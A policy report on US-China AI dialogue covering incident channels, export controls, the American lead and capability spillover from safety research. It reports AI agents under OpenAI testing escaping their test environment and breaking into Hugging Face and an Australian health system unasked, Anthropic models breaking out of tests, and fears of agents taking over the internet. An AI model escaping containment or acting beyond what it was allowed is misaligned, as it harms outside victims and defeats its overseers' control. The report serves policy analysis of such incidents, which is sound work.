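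Chinese officials evidently don't make chips a condition for talking. In September 2026, after Geneva, China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without any published promise on chips. In November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety three days after Washington had announced tighter rules. Nobody has yet tested whether Chinese officials would make chips a condition for joint research.

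Some projects would require almost no change to US chip export controls. Engineers don't need advanced American chips to screen DNA orders, exchange software fixes or share a filter for questions about nuclear weapons. But OpenSeek would split inference computing equally, which would require the United States to supply China with many of the chips it now restricts, unless China could make enough of its own.

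## The case for talks on shared risks without joint development

Many American specialists want a more modest arrangement than joint research, in which the two governments would warn each other about AI accidents and compare how they test models while each country kept building its own AI. "The name of the game is coordination, not cooperation," Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, told Shapero and Nazzaro (2026), in *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up*. By "cooperation" he probably meant working together on the same project.

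Scott Bessent has made a version of this approach American policy. When he proposed the incident channel in New York in September 2026, he said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

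Supporters disagree about what else to include. Kyle Chan expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants a further promise that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, calls for "a habit of talking" in its title. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limit on American companies, and warns that talks could drift towards one.

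### Why rivals would warn each other

The argument for such talks starts with mistakes that neither government wants. In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the error, according to a CNN report that Feng (2026) retells in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The Americans caught the mistake themselves, so a communication channel with China would have made no difference. If they had boarded the ship, they would have needed a quick way to explain the mistake to China, and the explanation would not have given China any technology.

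AI agents create another kind of mistake. In June 2026, agents from OpenAI got into an Australian government health system, and the Australian prime minister called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a think tank, asked in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* what would happen if the next target were a Chinese website. Washington would have to convince Beijing that the agents had acted on their own, and Chinese officials would have much less reason than Australian ones to believe it.

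In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the proposed channel as a confidence-building measure. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They don't limit what either side builds, and this one has no means of enforcement. In 1971, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to warn of planned missile launches, but both kept building missiles.

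An article in Lawfare proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement that could also require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, which both countries would want to keep secret. With a channel for accidents, they would have to disclose much less, because the victim of a cross-border break-in may already know that something has happened and mainly needs to learn who was responsible and whether it was intentional.

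Chris McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate on AI safety in good faith, but he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA. He also thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Supporters also argue that narrow promises survive bad relations better than broad ones. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies an advantage. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise to give notice when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network depends less on judging motives.

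In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite the US and Chinese militaries' talks on safety at sea as a model. They think dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, however, because China cancelled them in August 2022 over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Their narrow scope did not protect them from an unrelated dispute, though it may have made them easier to restart.

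### Which topics the two sides might agree on

A narrow dialogue still needs subjects that both governments want to discuss. To find them, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government policies and company documents on AI, reading each in its original language. They labelled the risks that each document raised and the methods it proposed for managing them, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They then rated the overlap between the two countries' documents on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

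They found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' documents in several areas, including concern about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms, and support for consulting a wide range of groups and using AI itself to improve safety. The overlap was weak on privacy, risk assessments, disclosure, legal liability, testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems) and controls on inputs such as data and computing power. On this evidence, those would be poor subjects for the first talks.

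This result is slightly awkward for the current American plan, because an incident channel is a form of disclosure and Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models is closely related to risk assessment. But weak overlap in documents doesn't prove disagreement, since one country may not have written much on a subject. The comparison also dates from May 2025, before California passed its incident-reporting law and before Mythos alarmed both governments. The strong overlaps call for some caution too, because almost any government will endorse reliable AI in writing.

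The two countries can also use the same words to mean different things. Kimmel points out that "secure and controllable" AI may mean AI that is safe for its users or AI that foreigners can't interfere with. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. He and Sisson set out their proposals in September, as The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

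Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety, all with experience of such talks, to rate 12 topics, some of them taken from Siddiqui and colleagues' paper. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for its value and for the chance that government talks would make progress on it. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic about nearly all of them. They gave better than even chances only to nuclear risk and to the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second would require fairly close cooperation, beyond exchanging warnings.

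When Kimmel combined the two scores, the leading topics were nuclear risk, misuse by non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger that models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The sample was small, with only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's contacts, but the ranking makes sense because neither government gains if a terrorist group obtains a biological weapon. Bessent believes Chinese officials have recently become more aware of this danger. They "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", he told Axios, as quoted in The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

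### How an incident channel would work

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what an incident channel would have to do. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and copied private code, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company.

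No government had to warn another about the Hugging Face breach, but one might have had to if the victim had been a similar platform in Shanghai. The dates below come from Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026) and Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

| Date | What happened | With a working channel and a Chinese victim |
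|---|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, models under test had reached the open internet, and OpenAI staff noticed | Probably no notice, as nobody knew of any harm abroad |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Beijing could ask Washington about the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity | OpenAI would report it to the US government |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | Washington could notify Beijing |
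| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Beijing would already have an explanation |

OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for about a week, so Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that time. The company later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The delay was longer in the Australian case, where OpenAI discovered the June intrusion in August and told the Australian government in September. A channel can therefore only be as fast as the companies' monitoring, and it should let the victim's government ask questions.

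#### The company reports at home

State law is the closest American equivalent to the domestic reporting that Paul Triolo considers essential. California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have since used as a model, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or less if someone is in imminent danger. The state can share reports with the federal government and doesn't have to release them to the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

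Yet the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A California emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, three of the law's four categories of incident plainly did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI thought the break-in might meet some of those conditions but was much less sure that it met them all. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 3 August to report, three weeks after the intrusion ended.

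OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for incidents in which a model under training or evaluation could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Anthropic also said in July that its models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

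China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe incident reporting in both countries as underdeveloped. They argue for starting to build the channel anyway, because waiting for perfect domestic systems could take too long.

#### The incident meets a threshold

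The two governments then have to agree on which incidents justify a notice. In VOA's report, Triolo suggests a fairly low threshold that would probably cover an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A Chinese version of the Hugging Face break-in would meet that threshold, but it might not meet Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm, or Elmgren and Koh's, which requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

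Triolo's lower threshold seems better because the channel is supposed to prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a break-in that does little damage can still look like preparation for something worse. It would produce more notices, some of them embarrassing, but the governments could sort them by urgency. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers for when and how officials use the channel, and would leave clearly hostile acts by either state to other channels.

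#### A named office sends the notice

Each government must also decide who sends and receives the message. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead for the United States, with technical support from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The department already runs the US end of a line for reducing nuclear risks, and CAISI already works with the leading AI companies. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead.

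Bessent's leadership of the talks complicates this, since the Treasury has neither role. Asia Society lists nine American offices and agencies with relevant expertise or authority and finds that none is clearly responsible for either model testing or risk talks with China. Unless Washington chooses one of them, an OpenAI employee with an urgent warning for Beijing might have to work out which one to call.

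#### The notice is useful but leaves out secrets

A notice in the Shanghai example might tell Chinese officials that agents from an American company's test had entered the platform between 11 and 13 July, that nobody had ordered them to, and that the company had stopped them. It could give the times and internet addresses involved, so that the platform's engineers could check their records, and name someone to contact. It would leave out how the company had trained the model and how the agents had got in, unless the engineers needed some of that information to fix the vulnerability.

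Elmgren and Koh want messages limited to technical facts, with no intelligence or attribution. The ban on attribution can't be absolute, because the most important fact in this message is that the agents were American and had acted without orders. Chinese officials might suspect that this is a cover story. Details that match the platform's records would make the message more credible, although they would not confirm why the incident happened.

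The Carnegie Endowment recommends involving frontier developers so that officials don't reveal company or national secrets by mistake. It also warns against sharing specialised knowledge in fields such as biology that could make misuse easier. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If one government used a notice to attack the other's systems or shame one of its companies, the other would probably include much less in its next notice or not send one.

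#### The gravest cases reach the leaders

Officials could handle the Hugging Face case without involving either president. Sisson thinks a warning should reach the leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. She and Jiang warn that a government could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

Existing lines are too slow for that. The two militaries' Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. Jiang proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents, whereas Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian offices because quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. The governments could have both, but they would have to decide in advance which line an operator should use, because an agent that got into a hospital network might look like a civilian accident to one government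 and a military attack to the other.

### Whether anyone would answer

The existing hotlines have a poor record. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

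Elmgren and Koh respond by proposing several design choices, including civilian hosts and regular exchanges in quiet periods so that staff know one another and the line stays in use. These would probably help with ordinary incidents. They are less convincing for a crisis, since China also suspended climate talks in 2022, even though those were civilian and unrelated to Taiwan.

The Belgrade case is especially relevant because the caller wanted to explain an accident to an angry victim, which is what the AI channel is for. Written notices would avoid part of the problem, because technical staff can read a message and check its details even if a minister shows anger by refusing a call. The channel is therefore more likely to help in the first hours of an incident, before leaders have taken public positions, than once a dispute is under way.

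### Whether such talks would stay shallow

Another worry is that officials who only exchange warnings will learn little. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September dialogue to consider sharing AI research as well. The 2024 Geneva meeting, where each side mostly presented its own position, suggests that talks without a practical task can achieve little.

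Supporters of the narrow approach would fill that gap with technical discussion. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with how to test models for extreme risks. It notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the results of Shanghai AI Lab's tests for such risks similar to his company's. If laboratories can reach similar findings separately, their governments can discuss those findings without sharing a model.

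Incidents would give the two sides more to discuss, and Godek and Elmgren want them to consult after each one and review what happened. For example, American and Chinese specialists could go through OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in together, asking why the company took so long to notice and whether their own monitoring would have done better. The discussion would be serious without anyone running an experiment.

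The objection still has some merit. Talks can spread a good testing method but won't produce one, and each side will learn only what the other chooses to disclose. How much the talks achieve will depend largely on who attends. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that both delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

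## The case for protecting the American lead first

Other Americans judge any cooperation with China mainly by how it affects the American lead in AI. They think joint research would do the United States more harm than good, because Chinese engineers would learn more from it than American engineers would. Some also doubt the value of official talks, since Chinese officials can use them to bargain for chips.

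### Why a lead might matter

The first reason is influence over how the world uses AI. Anthropic argued in a policy paper of May 2026 that democracies must lead because leading countries "can shape the rules and norms" for the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also fears that a Chinese lead would put projects linked to the Communist Party in a position to dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. China also has a policy of applying civilian technology to military ends, known as military-civil fusion, so joint work with a Chinese university could help the Chinese army.

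*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. A country needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers to turn a better model into a fleet of drones, and China is strong in manufacturing. This is a fair criticism. The military argument for protecting the lead is probably strongest for hacking, where a better model can do much of the damage by itself.

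Supporters also argue that American openness has already helped Chinese industry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers could not follow the Americans so closely. It calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind someone else to save energy. Chinese companies can distil American models, read about new techniques, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, and spies can steal secrets.

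Part of this estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It calculated that the top American laboratories' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. These figures give American companies a good reason to protect their models, but they are much weaker evidence against joint research, because Chinese companies can distill American models without a joint project.

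Another worry is that Beijing will use talks to get relief from export controls. Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan scholar who has proposed AI safeguards with Melanie Sisson, said in September 2026 that if Washington wanted cooperation on AI, China would also like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls and blacklists (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva and now works for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). If so, trading chips for promises about safety would be a bad deal for the United States. But the September dialogue suggests that talks don't have to lead to that trade.

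Finally, a clear lead may give the leader time to be careful. Amodei argued in January 2026 that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more cautiously, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). A company six months ahead of its rivals, unlike one a week ahead, can spend three months on extra tests and still be first.

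### Opposition in Congress

Some Republicans in Congress opposed even the narrowed Science and Technology Agreement, which leaves out AI. The night before the two governments signed the renewal in December 2024, 14 Republican lawmakers, including John Moolenaar, asked the Secretary of State to delay it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact*. They wanted to let the incoming Trump administration "either leave the agreement or negotiate a better deal".

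This was formally a request to wait, but waiting might have ended the agreement. Deborah Seligsohn, who studies US-China scientific relations at Villanova University, doubted that the new administration would have renewed it. But Trump's first administration renewed it in 2018, so she may have been wrong.

The State Department replied that new protections for research security and intellectual property made the agreement good for the United States. It gave earthquake sensor data as an example of suitable research. Sharing such data would hardly affect the American lead in AI, so the lawmakers' objection seems to reflect distrust of scientific ties with the Chinese government in general.

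### McGuire's case for limited talks

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees some use in the current talks but expects little more from them. He told a panel covered by VOA that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

Peter Salib, who had earlier proposed a joint US-China laboratory, sees the same obstacle. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Beijing will reject any agreement to slow AI that leaves China permanently second. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a deal that binds both countries. McGuire's reasoning supports the more modest course of keeping the incident channel and the exchange of views, without expecting China to agree to much else while the race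 is close.

### How Amodei combines slowing down with staying ahead

In January 2026, Amodei thought a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted American companies to slow down, but he still wanted China to stay behind.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

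The two aims fit together because Amodei treats the lead as a limited supply of time. Companies in democracies can slow down together only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects could overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead "as large as possible", through chip controls and measures against distillation and theft, and to use some of that time for safety. By ChinaTalk's figures, ending all drafting would roughly double the time available.

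Even a larger lead would eventually run out, so Amodei also wants an agreement with China as the last step of a three-step plan. First, companies would admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with serious attention to verification. It could cover military uses of biology and AI's ability to improve itself, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil* (2026). The steps need not happen in order, but Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls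 to slow AI*.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, is mostly about American law. He proposes, for example, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He again rejects a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants coordination with China on safety alongside firm export controls, and he applauds the incident channel in a footnote. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese remote access to data centres.

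The waiting period would use up only part of the lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with a wide margin of error. That is less than the smallest recent estimate of the American lead, about three months.

The same group thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that Washington was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have the United States continue only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

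Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, and nobody has a reliable estimate. If one or two years are enough, a lead protected by export controls might last for much of that time. If it takes many years, an agreement with China becomes essential, and the lead is useful mostly as leverage in the negotiations.

Chinese officials and state media criticized the September essay. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them, which gives Beijing another reason to doubt Amodei's motives. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst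 interviewed by The Indian Express, expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of any safety proposal that also preserves the American lead. China still agreed to the new dialogue less than two weeks after the essay appeared.

### Trump on winning and "joint guardrails"

Trump shares Amodei's wish to keep China behind but rejects the call to slow down. In September 2026 he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. He has also cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules at home.

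Trump has been more relaxed about chips than Amodei. He has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, and as of mid-September his administration had held off on sanctioning companies it accused of distillation. But in November it tightened the rules on remote access.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. He did not explain what the guardrails would be. An incident channel or a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would fit his wish to win, because neither would slow an American laboratory. A shared limit on the pace of AI research would be much harder to reconcile with that wish.

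### Whether a lead encourages care or haste

A narrow lead can just as easily become a reason to hurry. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On that reasoning, a month spent on safety takes a month off the lead. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), warn that when rivals stop communicating, mistrust can lead to reckless use of AI in conflicts.

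One reply to Sacks is that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than he assumes. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more but probably not eliminate it.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its main advantage is computing power, and it has about nine times as much for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack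 warns, however, that the lead is illusory if China can steal the models or the methods behind them, and that American laboratories are not yet on course to withstand attacks by a determined state.

These replies show that the United States could take more care without losing its lead, but companies may still prefer to use that lead to win customers. That is a good argument for the binding rules Amodei wants. Such rules may be hard to get, though, because Trump has used China as a reason for lighter ones.

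A very large lead also carries a risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculative, but it means that the "buffer" Amodei wants could make Chinese leaders fear they are running out of time to act. Official talks might reduce that fear by letting Washington explain its intentions, though Chinese officials would have little reason to accept reassurance alone.

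### Whether exclusion speeds up Chinese self-reliance

Strict controls may also encourage China to build replacements for American technology. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a long-running dispute between "hawks", who want to keep advanced technology at home, and opponents, who would export it widely so that the world depends on American products. The opponents fear that controls lead other countries to develop rivals to American technology, which may eventually surpass it.

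China's reluctance to order the H200 suggests that looser controls would not end its drive for self-reliance. But its own chips still lag far behind. Anthropic's May paper, as summarised by The Decoder, cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei would provide only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Controls have probably strengthened China's wish for its own chips, but they still seem to limit how much computing power it has.

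China can also retaliate. Kyle Chan told Bloomberg that Washington has to "tread carefully" because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Protecting the lead in AI could therefore damage other parts of the American economy and military.

### Dangers from Chinese models

An American lead does not prevent Chinese models from becoming dangerous. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says China will probably have a model as capable as Mythos within months. It expects whatever dangers people fear from the best American AI to come from Chinese AI about six months later. If the developer of such a model releases the weights, criminals anywhere could use it.

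A lead helps with this because defenders can use the American model to find and fix software flaws before a similar Chinese model becomes available. But six months may be too short for hospitals and power companies to update old systems, and a lead doesn't make Chinese developers add safeguards. To get those safeguards, American officials would have to persuade their Chinese counterparts, which is a strong reason to keep talking even if protecting the lead comes first.

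IFP combines the two approaches. It wants to preserve American leadership, partly by making sure companies can build data centres in the United States. It also recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to check that both sides follow them.

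## Does joint safety research make a rival's AI stronger?

Supporters of joint research and defenders of the American lead disagree partly about whether Chinese engineers who worked with Americans on making AI safer would also learn how to make it more powerful. Research meant to make AI systems safer has certainly made them more capable before, an effect called capability spillover. It is harder to establish how much this would help China in particular.

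### A safety method that made AI more useful

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, and if the formula is slightly wrong, the program may learn to do something useless or dangerous. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to do without the handwritten formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains how they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip:

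1. The robot moved at random.
2. A person watched two short clips of it and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.
3. The software worked out a reward formula that would explain the person's choices so far.
4. The robot practised to score well on that formula, while the person judged more clips.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose between pairs of video clips. This took about 900 choices and less than an hour. When the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, the backflip was clumsier. In other tasks, human feedback sometimes worked better than the normal reward. The method needed a person's opinion on less than 1% of what the program did. A method for telling machines what people want also made them better at some tasks, so there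 were signs of spillover from the start.

OpenAI later used RLHF on language models. Brain Drip's *Alignment & the ChatGPT Moment* reports that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The small model was better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more than GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, came out in November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months.

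Safety researchers still argue about how much RLHF research sped up AI. In the comments on Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano, who had led the 2017 work, guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by one to four weeks, and thought that other researchers would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Both are rough guesses about the speed of AI progress everywhere, not about which country gained.

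Developers once worried about the opposite effect, an "alignment tax", in which safety training makes a model less capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes research that found such a loss only in models with fewer than about 10 billion weights. If that holds for today's methods, Chinese companies have a commercial reason to adopt them, which is good for safety. In that case, Washington also could not easily share the methods without sharing some of their commercial value.

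RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American policy research organisation, describes three ways in which safety work can help a rival. First, the method itself may serve either side's goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, can train a model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. Second, a rival can use a safety test as training material. A model trained on hacking problems that were meant to identify dangerous models could become better at hacking. Third, a discovery may suggest a better design. Research on how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient models, which would be particularly valuable to Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips.

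### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to say which safety research rivals can share. They consider four risks:

- The work could advance AI everywhere, including abilities that nobody should want.
- It could advance the rival in particular and so narrow the leader's advantage.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the defences of a power grid.
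- It could give a partner the chance to sabotage a shared system or misuse it.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

Verification research looks for ways to check claims about an AI system, and checking a claim does not usually improve the system. An exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how software behaves, because it might reveal abilities the developer didn't know about. Rivals can avoid most of this risk by checking only agreed facts. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, similarly limited them to certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Exposing secrets is a bigger concern, because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see its security systems. A partner could also hide a flaw, or backdoor, in the checking software and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues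 propose publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about which results should stop a release. Writing them mostly means agreeing on what both sides already know, and requires no access to the other side's models. The problems are more political, because governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products. Some protocols also need care, since a detailed standard for protecting a model's weights could reveal weaknesses in existing defences.

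Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. Its risks are higher because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments could also train a more dangerous model, and either partner could tamper with it. But each side could see some of what the other was doing on a shared cluster, so it would be hard to hide a project there. The software that Britain and Singapore have released for running AI tests is much safer, since using it reveals little about anyone's own systems.

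Evaluations test what a model can do. To find its limits, testers try to get the best performance out of it, and their techniques can be valuable in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A weapons programme can also use a test to measure its progress. Tests for hacking or weapons may require secret expertise, unlike tests for false or biased answers. Joint testing may also give one partner unusual access to the model.

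Bucknall and colleagues rate the combinations as follows:

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
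| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification and protocols appear less risky because both can rely on knowledge the two sides already share. A protocol records that knowledge, and a verification method confirms that a stated fact is true. Infrastructure and evaluations are more likely to give a partner a new tool or technique.

These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from examples and did not attach a probability to "minimal" or count actual cases of spillover. None of them lists a Chinese affiliation, so the ratings don't show what Chinese experts would be afraid to share. The differences between ratings are also fairly small. No combination scores above "moderate", and the researchers say their ranking is not a reason to avoid work on infrastructure or evaluations.

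A more serious limitation is that none of the table's four areas covers new methods for training models to behave well or research on how models work internally. The paper mentions RLHF as an example of spillover, yet it rates neither field. The clearest known cases of spillover come from these two fields, so the mild ratings can't justify joint work in either.

### Disagreement over sharing tests

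The RAND commentary is more cautious and suggests that avoiding technical subjects altogether may be safer. It proposes that the two countries discuss risk management, red lines and incident reporting, which fits the low rating for protocols. Americans could also learn from China on these topics. When the commentary appeared in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

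Other specialists want to share the tests themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander call testing protocols and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) a key subject for the two governments. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) counts methods of testing for dangerous new abilities among the most valuable things the two governments could exchange. He acknowledges a "fine line" between learning to test for an ability and learning to build it, and proposes broader discussions of testing if the details prove too risky to share.

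Bucknall and colleagues did not study the benefits of cooperation, so this does not quite contradict them. An area can be both the riskiest to share and the most useful, so whether to share a test depends on what it contains.

### A joint test for help with biological weapons

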